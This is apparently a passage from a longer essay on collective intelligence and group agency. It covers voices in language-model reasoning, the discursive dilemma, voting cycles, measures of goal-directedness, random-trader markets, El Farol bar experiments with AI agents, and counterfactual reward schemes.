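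The judging model also divided the reasoning into separate voices and gave each a personality. In one creative-writing task it identified seven, including one that proposed bold alternatives and one that objected when they strayed from the original meaning. To test this method, Kim and colleagues tried it on transcripts of real debates with the speakers' names removed. The judge's estimates of the number of speakers closely tracked the true numbers, and with two speakers it attributed 82% of the words correctly. This shows that the judge can separate speakers when there are several. It doesn't show that there are several when one model argues with itself, because the judge could probably also separate the characters in dialogue written by a single novelist.

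The researchers then intervened in a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1. They found a pattern of activity in the model associated with expressions of surprise, such as "Oh!", mostly in conversations. They strengthened this pattern while the model solved arithmetic puzzles, such as making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4. (One answer is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.) Accuracy rose from 27.1% to 54.8%, and the model's written reasoning became more conversational. When they pushed the pattern in the opposite direction, accuracy fell to 23.8%.

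This is good evidence that the pattern affects reasoning, but it may not work by creating a conversation. Strengthening the pattern also made the model check its results and go back to try other approaches much more often. A person doing a tax return can mutter "wait, that can't be right" while checking a sum, without imagining a conversation with anyone.

Kim and colleagues also trained small models on either conversations or monologues that solved the same problems correctly, then rewarded the models for accurate answers. After 40 steps of the reward stage, one model reached about 38% accuracy when first trained on conversations and 28% when first trained on monologues. Another model reached 40% and 18%, respectively, after 150 steps. Conversation therefore seems to be a useful format for learning to reason. However, a version of the first model that had seen neither format eventually caught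 up, and it became more conversational along the way although nobody had rewarded it for that.

*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason not to assume that whatever becomes more common during training helps a model. The study examined 15,282 samples of written reasoning from 15 small models. Reasoning models expressed uncertainty far more often than ordinary ones, but answers that included such expressions were 14 to 16 percentage points less likely to be correct, partly because models hesitate more on hard problems. Across repeated attempts at the same problem by one reasoning model, expressing uncertainty made almost no difference to accuracy, while attempts in which the model corrected itself were about 27 percentage points more accurate. These are only correlations, but they suggest that internal argument is useful for the corrections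 it produces rather than the hesitation.

Kim and colleagues decline to say whether the model simulates a group of people or a single mind imagining one. Millhouse and colleagues require the parts of a collective intelligence to have some agency or ability to react themselves. The same network writes all of the model's voices and has access to everything they have written, even though they may appear to react to one another. None has private information, a memory of its own or the ability to leave. They also share the network's blind spots, so their errors are probably highly correlated. The model therefore seems more like one system using a conversational method, much as a person might prepare for a debate by arguing both sides.

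That method may still come from other people. Language models learn from text that people wrote, including a huge number of arguments and explanations. A model can get its way of reasoning from human groups without being a group, just as a person can.

### Collective stupidity

In *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*, the network scientist Holme (2026) replies to Evans and colleagues that groups also make people stupider. Holme suggests that collective intelligence and collective stupidity might at some point balance, so that more interaction would bring no further progress. One of Holme's examples, the diminishing return on scientific research, is weak because research could also be slowing down if the easier discoveries came first. There is better evidence for the general point in the finding that groups often fail to pool their facts, and in the students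 in Lille, who inherited one another's mistaken theories as well as their faster wheels.

Holme also thinks researchers should stop basing predictions about AI on analogies with human society, but admits to having just used one. AI agents currently resemble people because they learn from what people write, but developers may optimise them in ways that remove the resemblance.

Evans and colleagues suggest using research on human teams as a blueprint for the conversations inside AI models. But much of that research concerns problems that the voices in a model don't have. For example, a committee chair who asks the quietest member to speak may bring out a fact nobody else knows, but asking the quietest voice in a model's reasoning can't do this because every voice draws on the same knowledge.

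## When a group pursues something, whose goal is it?

English speakers often say that Microsoft intends to develop a new operating system, or that England wants to keep the pound. In *Against Group Cognitive States*, the philosopher Robert Rupert asks whether such sentences are literally true. Companies and countries often behave as if they wanted things, but a group can give that impression for several reasons, and sometimes the goal belongs entirely to its members.

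### Four ways to look purposeful

The members may share a goal. Two people who carry a heavy table upstairs both want it there. Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, describes two accounts of such cases, and on both the goal belongs to the members. For the philosopher Anthony Quinton, saying that the working class is determined to resist a law just means that all or most workers are. Michael Bratman also requires that each person intend that they act together, partly because the other intends it too, and that both know this. His account distinguishes two people carrying a table from two strangers who happen to run for the same bus shelter.

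Members may instead want different things and use a rule to combine their wishes. Friends who each prefer a different restaurant can take a vote and then all go to a place that most of them would not have picked. Their wishes alone do not explain where they eat, because another voting rule might have produced a different choice.

A group whose members follow local rules can look purposeful. If 80% of the food in an area is at one site and 20% at another, roughly 80% of the animals often end up at the first site, as though somebody had planned it. Rupert points out that a single great tit already divides its visits in proportion to the food it has found at each site, so the same split among a hundred great tits needs no further explanation. Each bird wants to eat, and the group's efficient use of the food is a by-product.

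Finally, a selection process may keep only the groups that behave in a certain way. For example, a town might have 100 bakeries, each of which always charges the price its founder happened to choose. If only those that charge about £3 a loaf cover their costs, only they will remain after a few years, and every baker will seem to have worked out the right price. If flour then becomes more expensive and a bakery has to charge £4 to survive, the existing bakeries will go on charging £3 until they close, and new ones that happen to charge £4 will replace them. The town's prices will have adapted to costs even though no bakery changed its price.

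### The discursive dilemma

The best-known argument that groups have attitudes of their own concerns groups that combine their members' views by a rule. It starts from a puzzle that the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager noticed in court decisions. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) give the example of three judges who must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. Under the law, the defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it.

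| | Was there a valid contract? | Did the defendant break it? | Is the defendant liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every judge reasons correctly, but the majority's views contradict one another. If the judges vote only on liability, they find the defendant not liable. If they vote on the two premises and derive the verdict from the results, they find the defendant liable, although only Judge 3 agrees with that verdict. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma because it can arise in any group that discusses connected questions.

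In their most striking example, no member agrees with the group's decision. Three workers who own a company are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a device that protects against electrocution. They agree that they should buy it only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker doubts a different one of these conditions and accepts the other two. All three therefore oppose the purchase, but each condition has the support of two workers. If they vote on the conditions separately and follow the results, they will buy a device that none of them thinks they should buy.

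List and Pettit proved that no voting rule can do all of the following: accept any combination of rational views from the members, treat all members alike, decide every question by the same standard and only from the votes on that question, and always produce a complete and consistent set of views.

The three judges show why. If a rule treats all judges and all questions alike, only the number of votes for a statement can matter. "Liable" has one vote and "not liable" has two, and the court must accept exactly one of these statements. If two votes are enough, the court finds the defendant "not liable" but also accepts that there was a contract and that the defendant broke it, which contradicts that finding. The alternative is an odd rule under which one vote is enough and two are not. The court then holds the defendant liable without accepting that there was a contract.

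So a group has to give something up. It can treat premises differently from conclusions, let a chair overrule the others, or demand unanimity and leave many questions undecided.

### Does consistency give a group a mind?

Pettit argues that no group with a purpose can tolerate contradictions for long, because its past decisions keep constraining its new ones. For example, the members of a political party might vote in March against raising taxes and in June for more defence spending. In September they must decide whether to spend more on everything else. One member would hold taxes down and pay for defence by cutting other spending. Another would hold taxes down, cut defence and spend more elsewhere. A third would raise taxes and spend more on both.

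Each member's preferred budget is coherent, but majorities favour no tax rise, more defence spending and more spending on everything else. A party that promised all three would look ridiculous. It could answer the September question in line with its earlier promises, or it could break one of them. But voters will not trust a party that keeps breaking its promises, so it must often make new decisions fit old ones, and sooner or later it will hold a position that most of its members reject.

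Pettit bases his case for group agents on this. An agent's beliefs and intentions have to fit together over time. For example, it must tend to drop a belief when the evidence turns against it, and to act on its intentions. A group can be relied on to do this if it makes its views consistent, but not if its views simply follow the latest majority. To stay consistent, it may have to form views that differ sharply from its members' views on the same question. Pettit concludes that such a group is an agent distinct from its members, though it could not exist without them. It is an unusual agent, since it has no perception or memory of its own and holds opinions on only a narrow range of matters.

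The argument is more convincing about a group's judgments than about its goals. The worker-owners all want to be safe and well paid, and they chose the procedure that led to the purchase. Their group acquires an intention that no member shares, which fits the definition of an emergent goal, but that intention serves aims every member already had. The dilemma does not produce a group with an ultimate purpose that none of its members share.

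### Individualist replies

Individualists accept that groups do things but deny that this requires a group agent. In *Is Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?*, the philosopher Kirk Ludwig argues that a group can solve a problem simply by several agents bringing the solution about, even if none of them could have solved it alone. "We moved the piano" can be true of four people because each of them helped, without the group being a fifth agent.

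Rupert objects that group minds explain nothing. Suppose Microsoft hires Sally. Members of a committee vote to appoint her, somebody sends the letter, and others arrange her key and her salary. Once we know what these people thought and did, an intention belonging to Microsoft itself adds nothing to the explanation.

Robert Goldstone and Todd Gureckis, who study collective behaviour, objected that this reasoning would rule out individual minds too, since in principle neurons explain everything Sally does. Rupert answers that psychology captures patterns in behaviour that have no natural description in terms of neurons, so we have good reason to believe that individuals have mental states. Because those states already explain the hiring, he argues, attributing further mental states to the company is redundant.

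This answer is persuasive for a hiring committee but harder to apply to the worker-owners, because their opinions about the device do not determine whether they will buy it. Three people with the same opinions would reject it if they voted on the conclusion. Rupert could reply that the workers' commitment to a voting procedure is also a fact about individuals, and that their opinions and this commitment together explain the purchase. That is correct, but an individualist explanation then has to include how the members have agreed to combine their views.

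Some defenders of group minds concede that group and individual mental states are not of the same specific kind, a move Rupert (2019) examines in *Group Minds and Natural Kinds*. The concession does little to weaken List's account of agency, which requires only something like beliefs and desires.

A more practical objection is that members may manipulate the procedure. In the contract case, Judge 1 believes there was a contract but wants the defendant to go free. If the court votes on the premises, Judge 1 can also vote "no" on the contract. Only one judge then votes that there was a contract, so the defendant wins. Someone who treated the court as a single agent would conclude that it doubted there was a contract, even though two of its three members believed there was one. To predict the court's next decision, we would need to know what Judge 1 was trying to achieve.

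### Majorities that run in a circle

Groups also have to choose between options, and majority voting can fail to produce a coherent goal. Suppose three ministers disagree about how to use a budget surplus.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minister A | Tax cut | Hospitals | Army |
| Minister B | Hospitals | Army | Tax cut |
| Minister C | Army | Tax cut | Hospitals |

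Ministers A and C prefer a tax cut to hospitals, A and B prefer hospitals to the army, and B and C prefer the army to a tax cut. Each preference has a two-to-one majority, so the majority's preferences form a cycle. Condorcet described this problem in 1785, in the same work as the jury theorem.

The result then depends on the order of the votes. If the ministers first choose between hospitals and the army, hospitals win and then lose to the tax cut. If they start with the tax cut and hospitals, the army wins in the end, and if they start with the army and the tax cut, hospitals do. Whoever chooses the order can therefore get any of the three outcomes. The government could even reconsider every year, moving from the tax cut to the army, then to hospitals and back to the tax cut. A majority would approve each change, even though the government would have to pay for all of them.

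If three people rank three options at random, the majority preferences form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, in 12 of the 216 possible cases, or about 6%. Cycles become more likely with more options, but they cannot occur if the options lie along a line, such as from low to high spending, and every member prefers options closer to their favourite.

List and Pettit compare their result with a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. Arrow considered rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into a coherent group ranking. He proved that if such a rule respects unanimous preferences and ranks any two options only by how the members rank those two, the group's ranking must always copy that of one particular member.

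A group can escape the circle if someone sets the agenda or has a casting vote. Its choices may then look like those of an agent with a steady goal, but that goal may be the chair's. So the coherence that Pettit takes as a sign of a group agent can also come from one member being in control.

### Testing a group for goals

Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed tests of agency that do not depend on what a system is made of, so in principle we can apply them to groups. Many go back to Dennett's intentional stance, the strategy of predicting what something will do by assuming that it acts rationally on beliefs and desires. This works well for a chess computer but is useless for a falling stone, because physics predicts the stone's path better than assuming it wants to reach the ground.

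In *Agents and Devices* (2018), Orseau, McGill and Legg turned this comparison into a calculation. A "device" description gives a rule for choosing a system's next move from what it has just encountered. An "agent" description names a goal and assumes that the system usually takes the best route to it. They used Bayes' rule to compare how probable each kind of description makes the observed behaviour.

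They tried this on an object moving through a small simulated world of walls and coloured balloons. When the object went straight to a balloon, its path was about 940 times more probable under the agent descriptions. When it moved along the walls, a simple rule about turning at walls explained the path better than a goal of avoiding them. For a school of golden shiners, the comparison could go either way. Each fish follows a simple rule, but "the school heads for the dark" predicts the school's path without tracking every fish.

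Predicting a system's behaviour well may not be enough to show that it has a goal. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) mention a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. They define agents as systems that would change their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit meets this definition because it would choose another price if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to price. The rock would stay the same size if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts this definition for systems made up of AI agents and people, and calls the property "functional agency".

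Under this definition, Kenton and colleagues do not count a thermostat as an agent by itself, but they do count the thermostat together with the process that created it. If engineers changed a heater so that it cooled the room, an existing thermostat would still switch it on in the cold, but designers who knew of the change would have built a different thermostat. Similarly, no single bakery changes its price when flour becomes more expensive, but the town's bakeries as a population do, if we include the process that closes the unprofitable ones.

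MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how much a goal helps to predict behaviour, compared with assuming that the system acts at random. In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves one way or the other. If it moves towards the cheese with probability p, whichever side the cheese is on, its score is

goal-directedness = ln 2 + p ln p + (1 − p) ln (1 − p)

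A mouse that moves at random (p = 0.5) scores 0, one that moves towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that always does so scores 0.69. A mouse that always moves away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident.

### Three mice and two advisers

Suppose three mice are harnessed together and go whichever way the majority pulls. Each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is then right 89.6% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2), so the group scores 0.36 on this measure, nearly twice the score of one mouse.

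The group's higher score does not make the goal its own. The group scores higher because it performs better, and each mouse wants the cheese anyway. If we score the three pulls as separate decisions, they provide about 0.19 each, or 0.58 in total, which is more evidence of a goal than the group's single movement provides. Describing the individual mice is better here, and it also predicts more, such as what each mouse would do if we took off the harness.

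A different group gives the opposite result. Suppose a cart has two advisers. One always says to go towards the smell of cheese, and the other always says to go away from it. The cart picks one to follow at random, with probability proportional to the adviser's weight. After each trial, the weight of the adviser who pointed to the cheese doubles.

Suppose the weights stand at 8 to 1 in favour of the first adviser when an experimenter starts blowing the smell in from the wrong side, so that following it leads away from the cheese. After three trials the weights are 8 to 8, and after six they are 8 to 64. The cart then follows the second adviser eight times out of nine and finds the cheese as often as it did before the change. Neither adviser has changed, so each fails Kenton and colleagues' test, but the whole group passes it.

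Evidence like this favours the group description, because the group changes what it does when the consequences change, and its members' own goals do not explain the change. A bee swarm is a less clear case because each scout already prefers good sites.

Whose goal it is also depends on where the rule for changing the weights came from. If an engineer wrote it so that the cart would find cheese, the goal came from the engineer, just as a thermostat's comes from its designers. The goal would be emergent if nobody had intended it, for instance if many groups had arrived at different rules by chance and those that failed to find cheese had starved.

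These tests are hard to use on real groups. MacDermott and colleagues warn that the result depends heavily on which outcomes the researcher measures. Almost anything looks perfectly goal-directed if we take its goal to be doing exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues' measure requires researchers to try out different behaviour in the same environment, and Kenton and colleagues' test requires them to change the consequences of actions. Researchers can do both in a simulation, but not with a national government.

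### Firms and states

Some writers consider firms and states to be superhuman agents. For example, AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* describes groups and institutions as "intelligences that routinely outperform individual humans". This claim is about performance and leaves open whether a firm has any goals beyond those of its owners, managers and staff.

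"The firm wants profit" can describe any of the four cases. The partners in a small law firm may all want profit. The directors of a larger company may disagree about what it is for and settle it by vote. Sales staff may each follow a bonus scheme and together produce a strategy that nobody chose. Or a firm may have habits that happen to be profitable, while firms with other habits have gone bankrupt. These firms could look the same in a good year and behave very differently when conditions change. If the only way to stay profitable were to move abroad, the partners would probably consider it, while the firm that had survived on lucky habits would carry on.

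It also matters who counts as a member. In *Do corporations have minds of their own?* (2017), Ludwig explains talk of corporate goals in terms of individuals acting in roles the corporation gives them, and identifies the corporation with its shareholders. This conflicts with how American law treats companies. Macey and Strine (2020) criticise the US Supreme Court for describing corporations as "associations of citizens" in *Citizens United*, its decision on political spending by companies. They argue that a corporation is legally autonomous and distinct from the people who own its stock.

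The legal point does not refute Ludwig, since the law can also recognise a shell company that has no staff and makes no decisions. A more serious difficulty for Ludwig is that many shareholders own their shares through pension funds and could not name the companies, so their intentions can hardly explain why a company chose a particular price or product. Ludwig can answer that people often act through representatives, as a client does when a lawyer signs a document the client hasn't read.

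The best evidence that a firm has goals of its own would be that it kept pursuing them as its people came and went. If every manager leaves within ten years and the firm still pursues the same strategy, "the firm wants to dominate the market" predicts its behavior better than a list of the original managers' wishes. But each new manager may adopt the strategy because the job and its bonus require it. Such a manager would also change a price if customers became more sensitive to it, so the manager passes the causal test just as the firm does.

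A clearer case would be a company whose directors would all rather drop a product, but whose procedures commit the company to selling it, much as the worker-owners' procedure committed them to buying the device. If the company then found new suppliers and moved factories to keep selling the product, the company's goal would explain actions that the directors' views about the product did not. We would still have to rule out simpler explanations, such as the directors' wish to keep their jobs.

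An observer can also mistake a means for an end. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if decisions affect a final goal only through an intermediate outcome, then by their measure the decisions will appear at least as directed at that outcome as at the goal. Suppose a charity's fundraisers can help the poor only through the money they bring in. Their decisions will look at least as directed at money as at helping the poor, even if everyone in the charity cares only about the poor. The same caution applies to claims that all firms ultimately want money or that all states ultimately want power, because money and power are useful for almost any other aim.

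States are an especially good example of groups that may be agents only on certain matters. Like Pettit's party, a government can act on a commitment that most of its current members dislike, such as a treaty signed by its predecessors. The same government may keep reversing its decisions about the budget. We can then reasonably treat the state as an agent when we predict whether it will keep the treaty, but look at the individual ministers and the order of their votes when we predict what it will spend.

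## Can an individual plan when the outcome depends on everyone?

A commuter who leaves home at six to avoid traffic is planning. She predicts how busy the roads will be at different times and picks the best time to leave. But the traffic depends on when everybody else leaves, and if enough people also choose six, it becomes the worst time to drive.

When an outcome depends on the sum of many choices, one person may be unable to predict the total or change it. Suppose 100 people share a car park with 60 spaces, and each drives to work on 60% of days, independently of the others. One person's driving makes the car park overflow only if exactly 60 of the other 99 have come, which happens on about 8% of days. With 10,000 people and 6,000 spaces, one person makes that difference on only about 0.8% of days. A sceptic can conclude that individual plans explain nothing here, because the car park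 would fill much the same way if everyone decided at random.

People who can't change a total can still plan around it. A driver who knows that the car park fills up on Mondays can take the bus that day. Planning may therefore help the planner even when it explains little about the group.

### Prices and random traders

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no central authority could plan an economy well, because the necessary knowledge never exists in one place. A shipper knows which steamers are sailing half empty, and a factory manager knows which machine is idle. Such facts change quickly, and official statistics leave them out.

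Prices let people respond to events they don't know about. In Hayek's example, tin becomes scarce because a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for it. The price rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less tin or switch to substitutes. Few of them know why tin became scarce, and they don't need to know to respond to the higher price.

This is an argument against central planning, but not against planning by individuals. Hayek described competition as "decentralized planning by many separate persons". He argued that an economy runs smoothly because people keep making deliberate adjustments, not because random changes cancel out. For example, one supplier steps in when another fails to deliver.

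Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, found that a market can do well with very little deliberation by its traders. They simulated a double auction, in which buyers and sellers both call out prices and trade when a bid meets an offer. Sunder (2022), in *The Importance of Structural Rationality*, recalls that the idea came from a course in which students wrote trading programs and wanted to compete against one written by their teacher. The program he and Gode wrote was one line long, and its traders had no memory and did not learn. Each seller asked for a random price between its cost and $200, and each buyer offered a random price between zero and what the item was worth to it.

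Gode and Sunder measured efficiency, the total gain from all trades as a share of the largest possible gain. It was about 99% with 12 random traders, almost the same as with 12 human traders. They spent months looking for a software error that would explain this and didn't find one.

A simpler auction shows why random bids can work. Ann and Ben both want an item that costs its seller nothing. It is worth £100 to Ann and less to Ben. Each bids a random amount between zero and what the item is worth to them, and the higher bid wins.

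| Value to Ben | Chance that Ben wins | Gain lost if he does | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| £10 | 5% | £90 | £4.50 |
| £50 | 25% | £50 | £12.50 |
| £90 | 45% | £10 | £4.50 |

Ben rarely outbids Ann if the item is worth little to him. If it is worth nearly as much to him as to her, he often outbids her, but the loss is small. The expected loss is at most £12.50, so the auction captures at least 87.5% of the possible gain. Even with an unlimited number of rivals like Ben, awarding the item to the highest bidder captures at least 75% on average. According to Sunder, letting sellers name prices as well raises this to 81%.

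Despite their name, these traders have a goal and some judgment, because they refuse every losing deal. In *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, Gjerstad and Shachat object to Gode and Sunder's description of the limit on bids as a budget constraint that the market imposes. A market can stop buyers from spending money they don't have, but it can't stop a buyer with £200 from paying £150 for something they value at £100, because only the buyer knows that value. When Gode and Sunder let their random traders accept losses, the market was no longer efficient.

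The random traders did worse on prices than on efficiency. In *Zero is Not Enough*, Cliff and Bruten (1997) showed that their average price can be far from what economic theory predicts if supply and demand are not symmetrical. Suppose every seller has a cost of £50 and there are more sellers than buyers. Competition should push the price down to about £50, but random sellers never ask for less than £50 and usually ask for more, so the average price stays too high. When Cliff and Bruten gave the traders a very simple ability to learn, their prices came much closer to those of human traders. Gjerstad and Shachat report that prices within a trading period typically had a standard deviation of 8.5 with random traders, but only 1.7 with people and with a program that learned from recent bids.

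A well-designed market needs traders to avoid losses and, for prices to stay steady, to learn a little, but it doesn't need them to plan far ahead. A trader can still profit by planning. If Ann knew that the item was worth £50 to Ben, she could bid £51 and win every time. Wright and Wellman, in *Evaluating the Stability of Non-Adaptive Trading in Continuous Double Auctions*, found that a program trained by reinforcement learning could find profitable ways to depart from simple random strategies. Much of a skilled trader's gain may come from other traders, in which case skill affects who gets the money more than how much there is.

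### A forecast that defeats itself

Prices help people plan because prices usually adjust when too many people want the same thing. Often nothing adjusts in this way. Arthur (1994), in *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality*, imagined 100 people who decide each week whether to go to a bar inspired by El Farol in Santa Fe. The evening is enjoyable if fewer than 60 come. The 100 people can't consult one another, and they know only how many came in past weeks.

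Suppose all 100 people expect this week's attendance at the bar to match last week's, which was 35. They all go. The next week they all expect a crowd and stay at home, and the week after that they all go again. A cleverer forecast would also be wrong if everyone used it, because they would all go if it predicted a quiet bar and all stay at home if it predicted a crowded one.

Arthur therefore gave simulated customers different forecasting rules, such as "the same as two weeks ago" or "the average of the last four weeks". Each customer had a small collection of rules and acted on whichever had been most accurate so far. Attendance kept fluctuating but averaged 60. At any time, about 40% of the rules in use predicted more than 60 people and 60% fewer, though the customers in each group kept changing. If too many customers had relied on rules that predicted a crowd, the bar would have been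 quiet, and customers would have abandoned those rules.

This result only partly supports the sceptic. No customer planned for an average of 60, and none could find a rule that worked forever. But attendance settled around 60 because each customer made forecasts, checked them and dropped the bad ones. If they had all kept one fixed rule, the bar would have kept swinging between full and empty.

### Do smarter agents make it worse?

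If the problem arises because agents reason alike, more capable agents might make it worse by all reaching the same conclusion. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, tested a version of the bar problem on seven AI agents, each running a small language model. The "bar" was a resource, such as a set of charging points, that could serve between one and six agents at a time. In each round, each model received the recent numbers of users and predicted the next number, which a program converted into a probability that there would be room. Each agent also had a disposition, ranging from always following its model's forecast to always doing the opposite.

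Johnson compared five populations. In the simplest, each agent flipped a coin weighted so that average demand matched capacity. The more sophisticated populations had a mixture of models, adjusted their dispositions with experience, or formed groups of agents with similar dispositions. When the resource could serve fewer than about half of the agents, the coin-flippers overloaded it least often. When it could serve more than half, the most sophisticated populations did best and hardly ever overloaded it.

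When there was room for only one agent, the population that formed groups overloaded the resource in 91.5% of rounds, whereas agents choosing at random would have done so in only about 26%. Groups still reduced overload under scarcity compared with the same learning agents without groups. The agents usually split into two opposing groups of three and one loner, which limited how many moved together.

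The comparison is weaker evidence against intelligence than the title suggests. The coin-flippers are simple, but whoever weighted their coins had to know the capacity and the number of agents, which the other agents did not know. The crossover near one half is probably also largely due to the design, because Johnson spread the starting dispositions evenly between following the forecast and opposing it. If the models make similar forecasts, about half of the agents will try to use the resource whatever the forecast is. That means three or four users, which is too many for one or two places but fits easily into five or six.

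When resources are abundant, "better" also means only less overload. With five places, a population of coin-flippers sends five agents to the resource on average and overloads it about 36% of the time. Johnson reports that the population with groups sent only three or four, so it avoided overload partly by leaving places empty. When there was one place, followers in that population "won" 84% of rounds, but staying away from an overloaded resource also counted as a win. The resource was overloaded in 91.5% of rounds, so most of those wins gave the agent nothing to use.

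Johnson's populations differed in variety and learning, but all used tiny models. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) compared commercial models of different sizes and told them the rules, the capacity and the number of players. When four agents competed for two places, larger models such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds and smaller ones in 53.8%, while random choice would have done so in 31.25%. The authors warn that the runs also differed in other ways, including the personalities they assigned to the agents. When three agents competed for one place, overload ranged from 25% if all were cautious to 89% if all were optimists.

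These studies give good evidence that similar decisions cause overload, but weaker evidence that intelligence does. The agents also could not talk to each other. Four people who could talk would soon agree on a rota that filled both places every time without overloading them.

### Rewarding one member's effect

Agents that can't communicate may still learn to coordinate if each one can tell what difference its own choice made. Researchers in multi-agent learning call the problem of working out that difference the credit assignment problem. If a team of 100 robots scores three points more than yesterday, a robot that changed its behaviour can't tell from the score whether the change helped, hurt or made no difference.

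The computer scientists David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer proposed giving each member a reward equal to the group's score minus the score it would have had without that member. Suppose three robots search for survivors, and the group scores one point for each site that at least one robot searches. Two robots search the north site and one searches the south site, so the group scores two points.

| Robot | Site | Shared reward | Equal split of each site's point | Group's result minus result without the robot |
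|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | North | 2 | 0.5 | 2 − 2 = 0 |
| B | North | 2 | 0.5 | 2 − 2 = 0 |
| C | South | 2 | 1 | 2 − 1 = 1 |

Robots A and B both search the north site, and each gets a reward of 0 because the other would have covered it anyway. If B moves to an unsearched third site, the group's score rises from 2 to 3 and B's reward rises from 0 to 1. The two increases always match, because B's reward is the group's score minus what the others would have scored without B, and B's choice can't affect the amount subtracted. A robot can therefore never raise its own reward by lowering the group's score. A shared reward has this property too, but it also varies with everything the other robots do, which makes it harder to learn from.

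*Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* (Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer, 1999) tested three kinds of reward on a bar problem with 168 agents and seven nights. A night was most valuable with six customers and nearly worthless with a large crowd. After 2,000 weeks, the group averaged 13.05 with Wolpert and Tumer's reward, close to the maximum of about 13.2, and 6.01 with a shared reward. With the shared reward, the group took 6,500 weeks to reach the best result, more than 30 times as long as with Wolpert and Tumer's.

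Splitting each night's value equally among its customers gave the worst score, 3.25, though it sounds fairest. An agent on a packed night received almost nothing, so it gained by switching to a night with only six customers, even though a seventh slightly reduced that night's total value. Enough agents switched to ruin every night. Under Wolpert and Tumer's reward, the seventh customer received slightly less than zero, so it had a reason to stay away.

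The best arrangement was also bad for most of the agents, because it put six on each of six nights and the other 132 on the seventh. Programs will follow this arrangement if their designer rewards them for it, but people would want to take turns.

Later experiments have confirmed that counterfactual rewards can speed up learning. *Counterfactual rewards promote collective transport using individually controlled swarm microrobots* (2024) reports that physical microrobots learned faster and performed better with these rewards than with a team reward. *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (2026) reports that a measure of burning in simulated firefighting fell from 26.6% with a shared reward to 20.9% with counterfactual rewards. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) applies the same idea to language models by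 removing one agent and keeping the others fixed.

The method still doesn't let a member plan alone. If A and B both respond to their zero reward by moving to the third site, nobody searches the north, and the group still scores 2. The method also doesn't reward a member for going first. *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* (2026) describes a standard test in which some sites need several robots at once. The first robot to arrive at such a site earns nothing, because its presence makes no difference until the others join it. *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) points out that when a member's absence puts the others in an unfamiliar situation, the reward partly measures how well they cope.

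### Is long-term planning a habit that people learn from others?

A more radical view is that individuals do little long-term planning at all, and that what looks like planning is a collection of separate habits picked up from the people around them. Many school-leavers apply to university because their friends are applying and their parents expect it, not because they have compared the lives they might lead. Such habits look purposeful because the ones that work tend to persist in a culture, just as bakeries that happen to charge a profitable price tend to stay in business.

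Supporters of this view can point to another credit problem, caused by delay rather than by other people. Trial and error works when results come quickly, but nobody can learn to save for retirement that way, because the result comes only once, decades later. Most people save because an employer or a parent told them to.

The rival view is that people use a model of the world to predict what each option would lead to. The two views differ about what people do when circumstances change. In 2011 the neuroscientist Nathaniel Daw and colleagues tested this over a few seconds. People made a first choice that usually led to one screen but occasionally to another, then a second choice that might win money. Suppose somebody wins on the screen that their first choice rarely leads to. Someone acting from habit would repeat that first choice, while someone using a model would switch to the option that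 usually leads to the winning screen. People's choices showed a mixture of both.

That experiment provides little evidence about plans that take years, and supporters of the habit view can accept that people plan in their immediate surroundings. The Moon landing is a better counterexample, because nobody could have had a habit of flying to the Moon. In 1962 NASA compared the weight, cost and time of several ways to get there, including a direct flight and a separate landing craft that would rejoin its mother ship in lunar orbit. It chose the separate craft and landed people on the Moon seven years later.

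People can learn from others how to compare options, as engineers do, and still predict and compare the consequences themselves. For example, a saver who learned about compound interest from a teacher can work out that £100 at 5% a year will grow to about £704 in 40 years, and can change the plan if interest rates fall.

The habit view is therefore probably right about where many plans come from and about much everyday behaviour, but it doesn't show that people can't plan. We could test particular cases as we tested groups for goals, by changing the consequences. If degrees stopped leading to better jobs, school-leavers who plan would reconsider soon after they found out, while those who follow a custom would carry on until the custom changed.

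### Plans that fit together

Michael Bratman argues that plans are useful partly because they make people predictable. Someone who has settled on a plan doesn't keep reconsidering it, so others can build their own plans around it. When people act together, he adds, the details of their plans must also mesh. Two people who both intend to paint a house together will fail if one insists on red all over and the other on blue.

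This removes much of the difficulty in the bar problem. In the rota for four people and two places, each person can predict who will turn up because the others have committed to it. Each person's plan also matters, because anyone who comes on the wrong day causes an overload. The good result depends on everyone, but we can't explain it without the individual plans. This is true whether or not the four people also count as a group agent.

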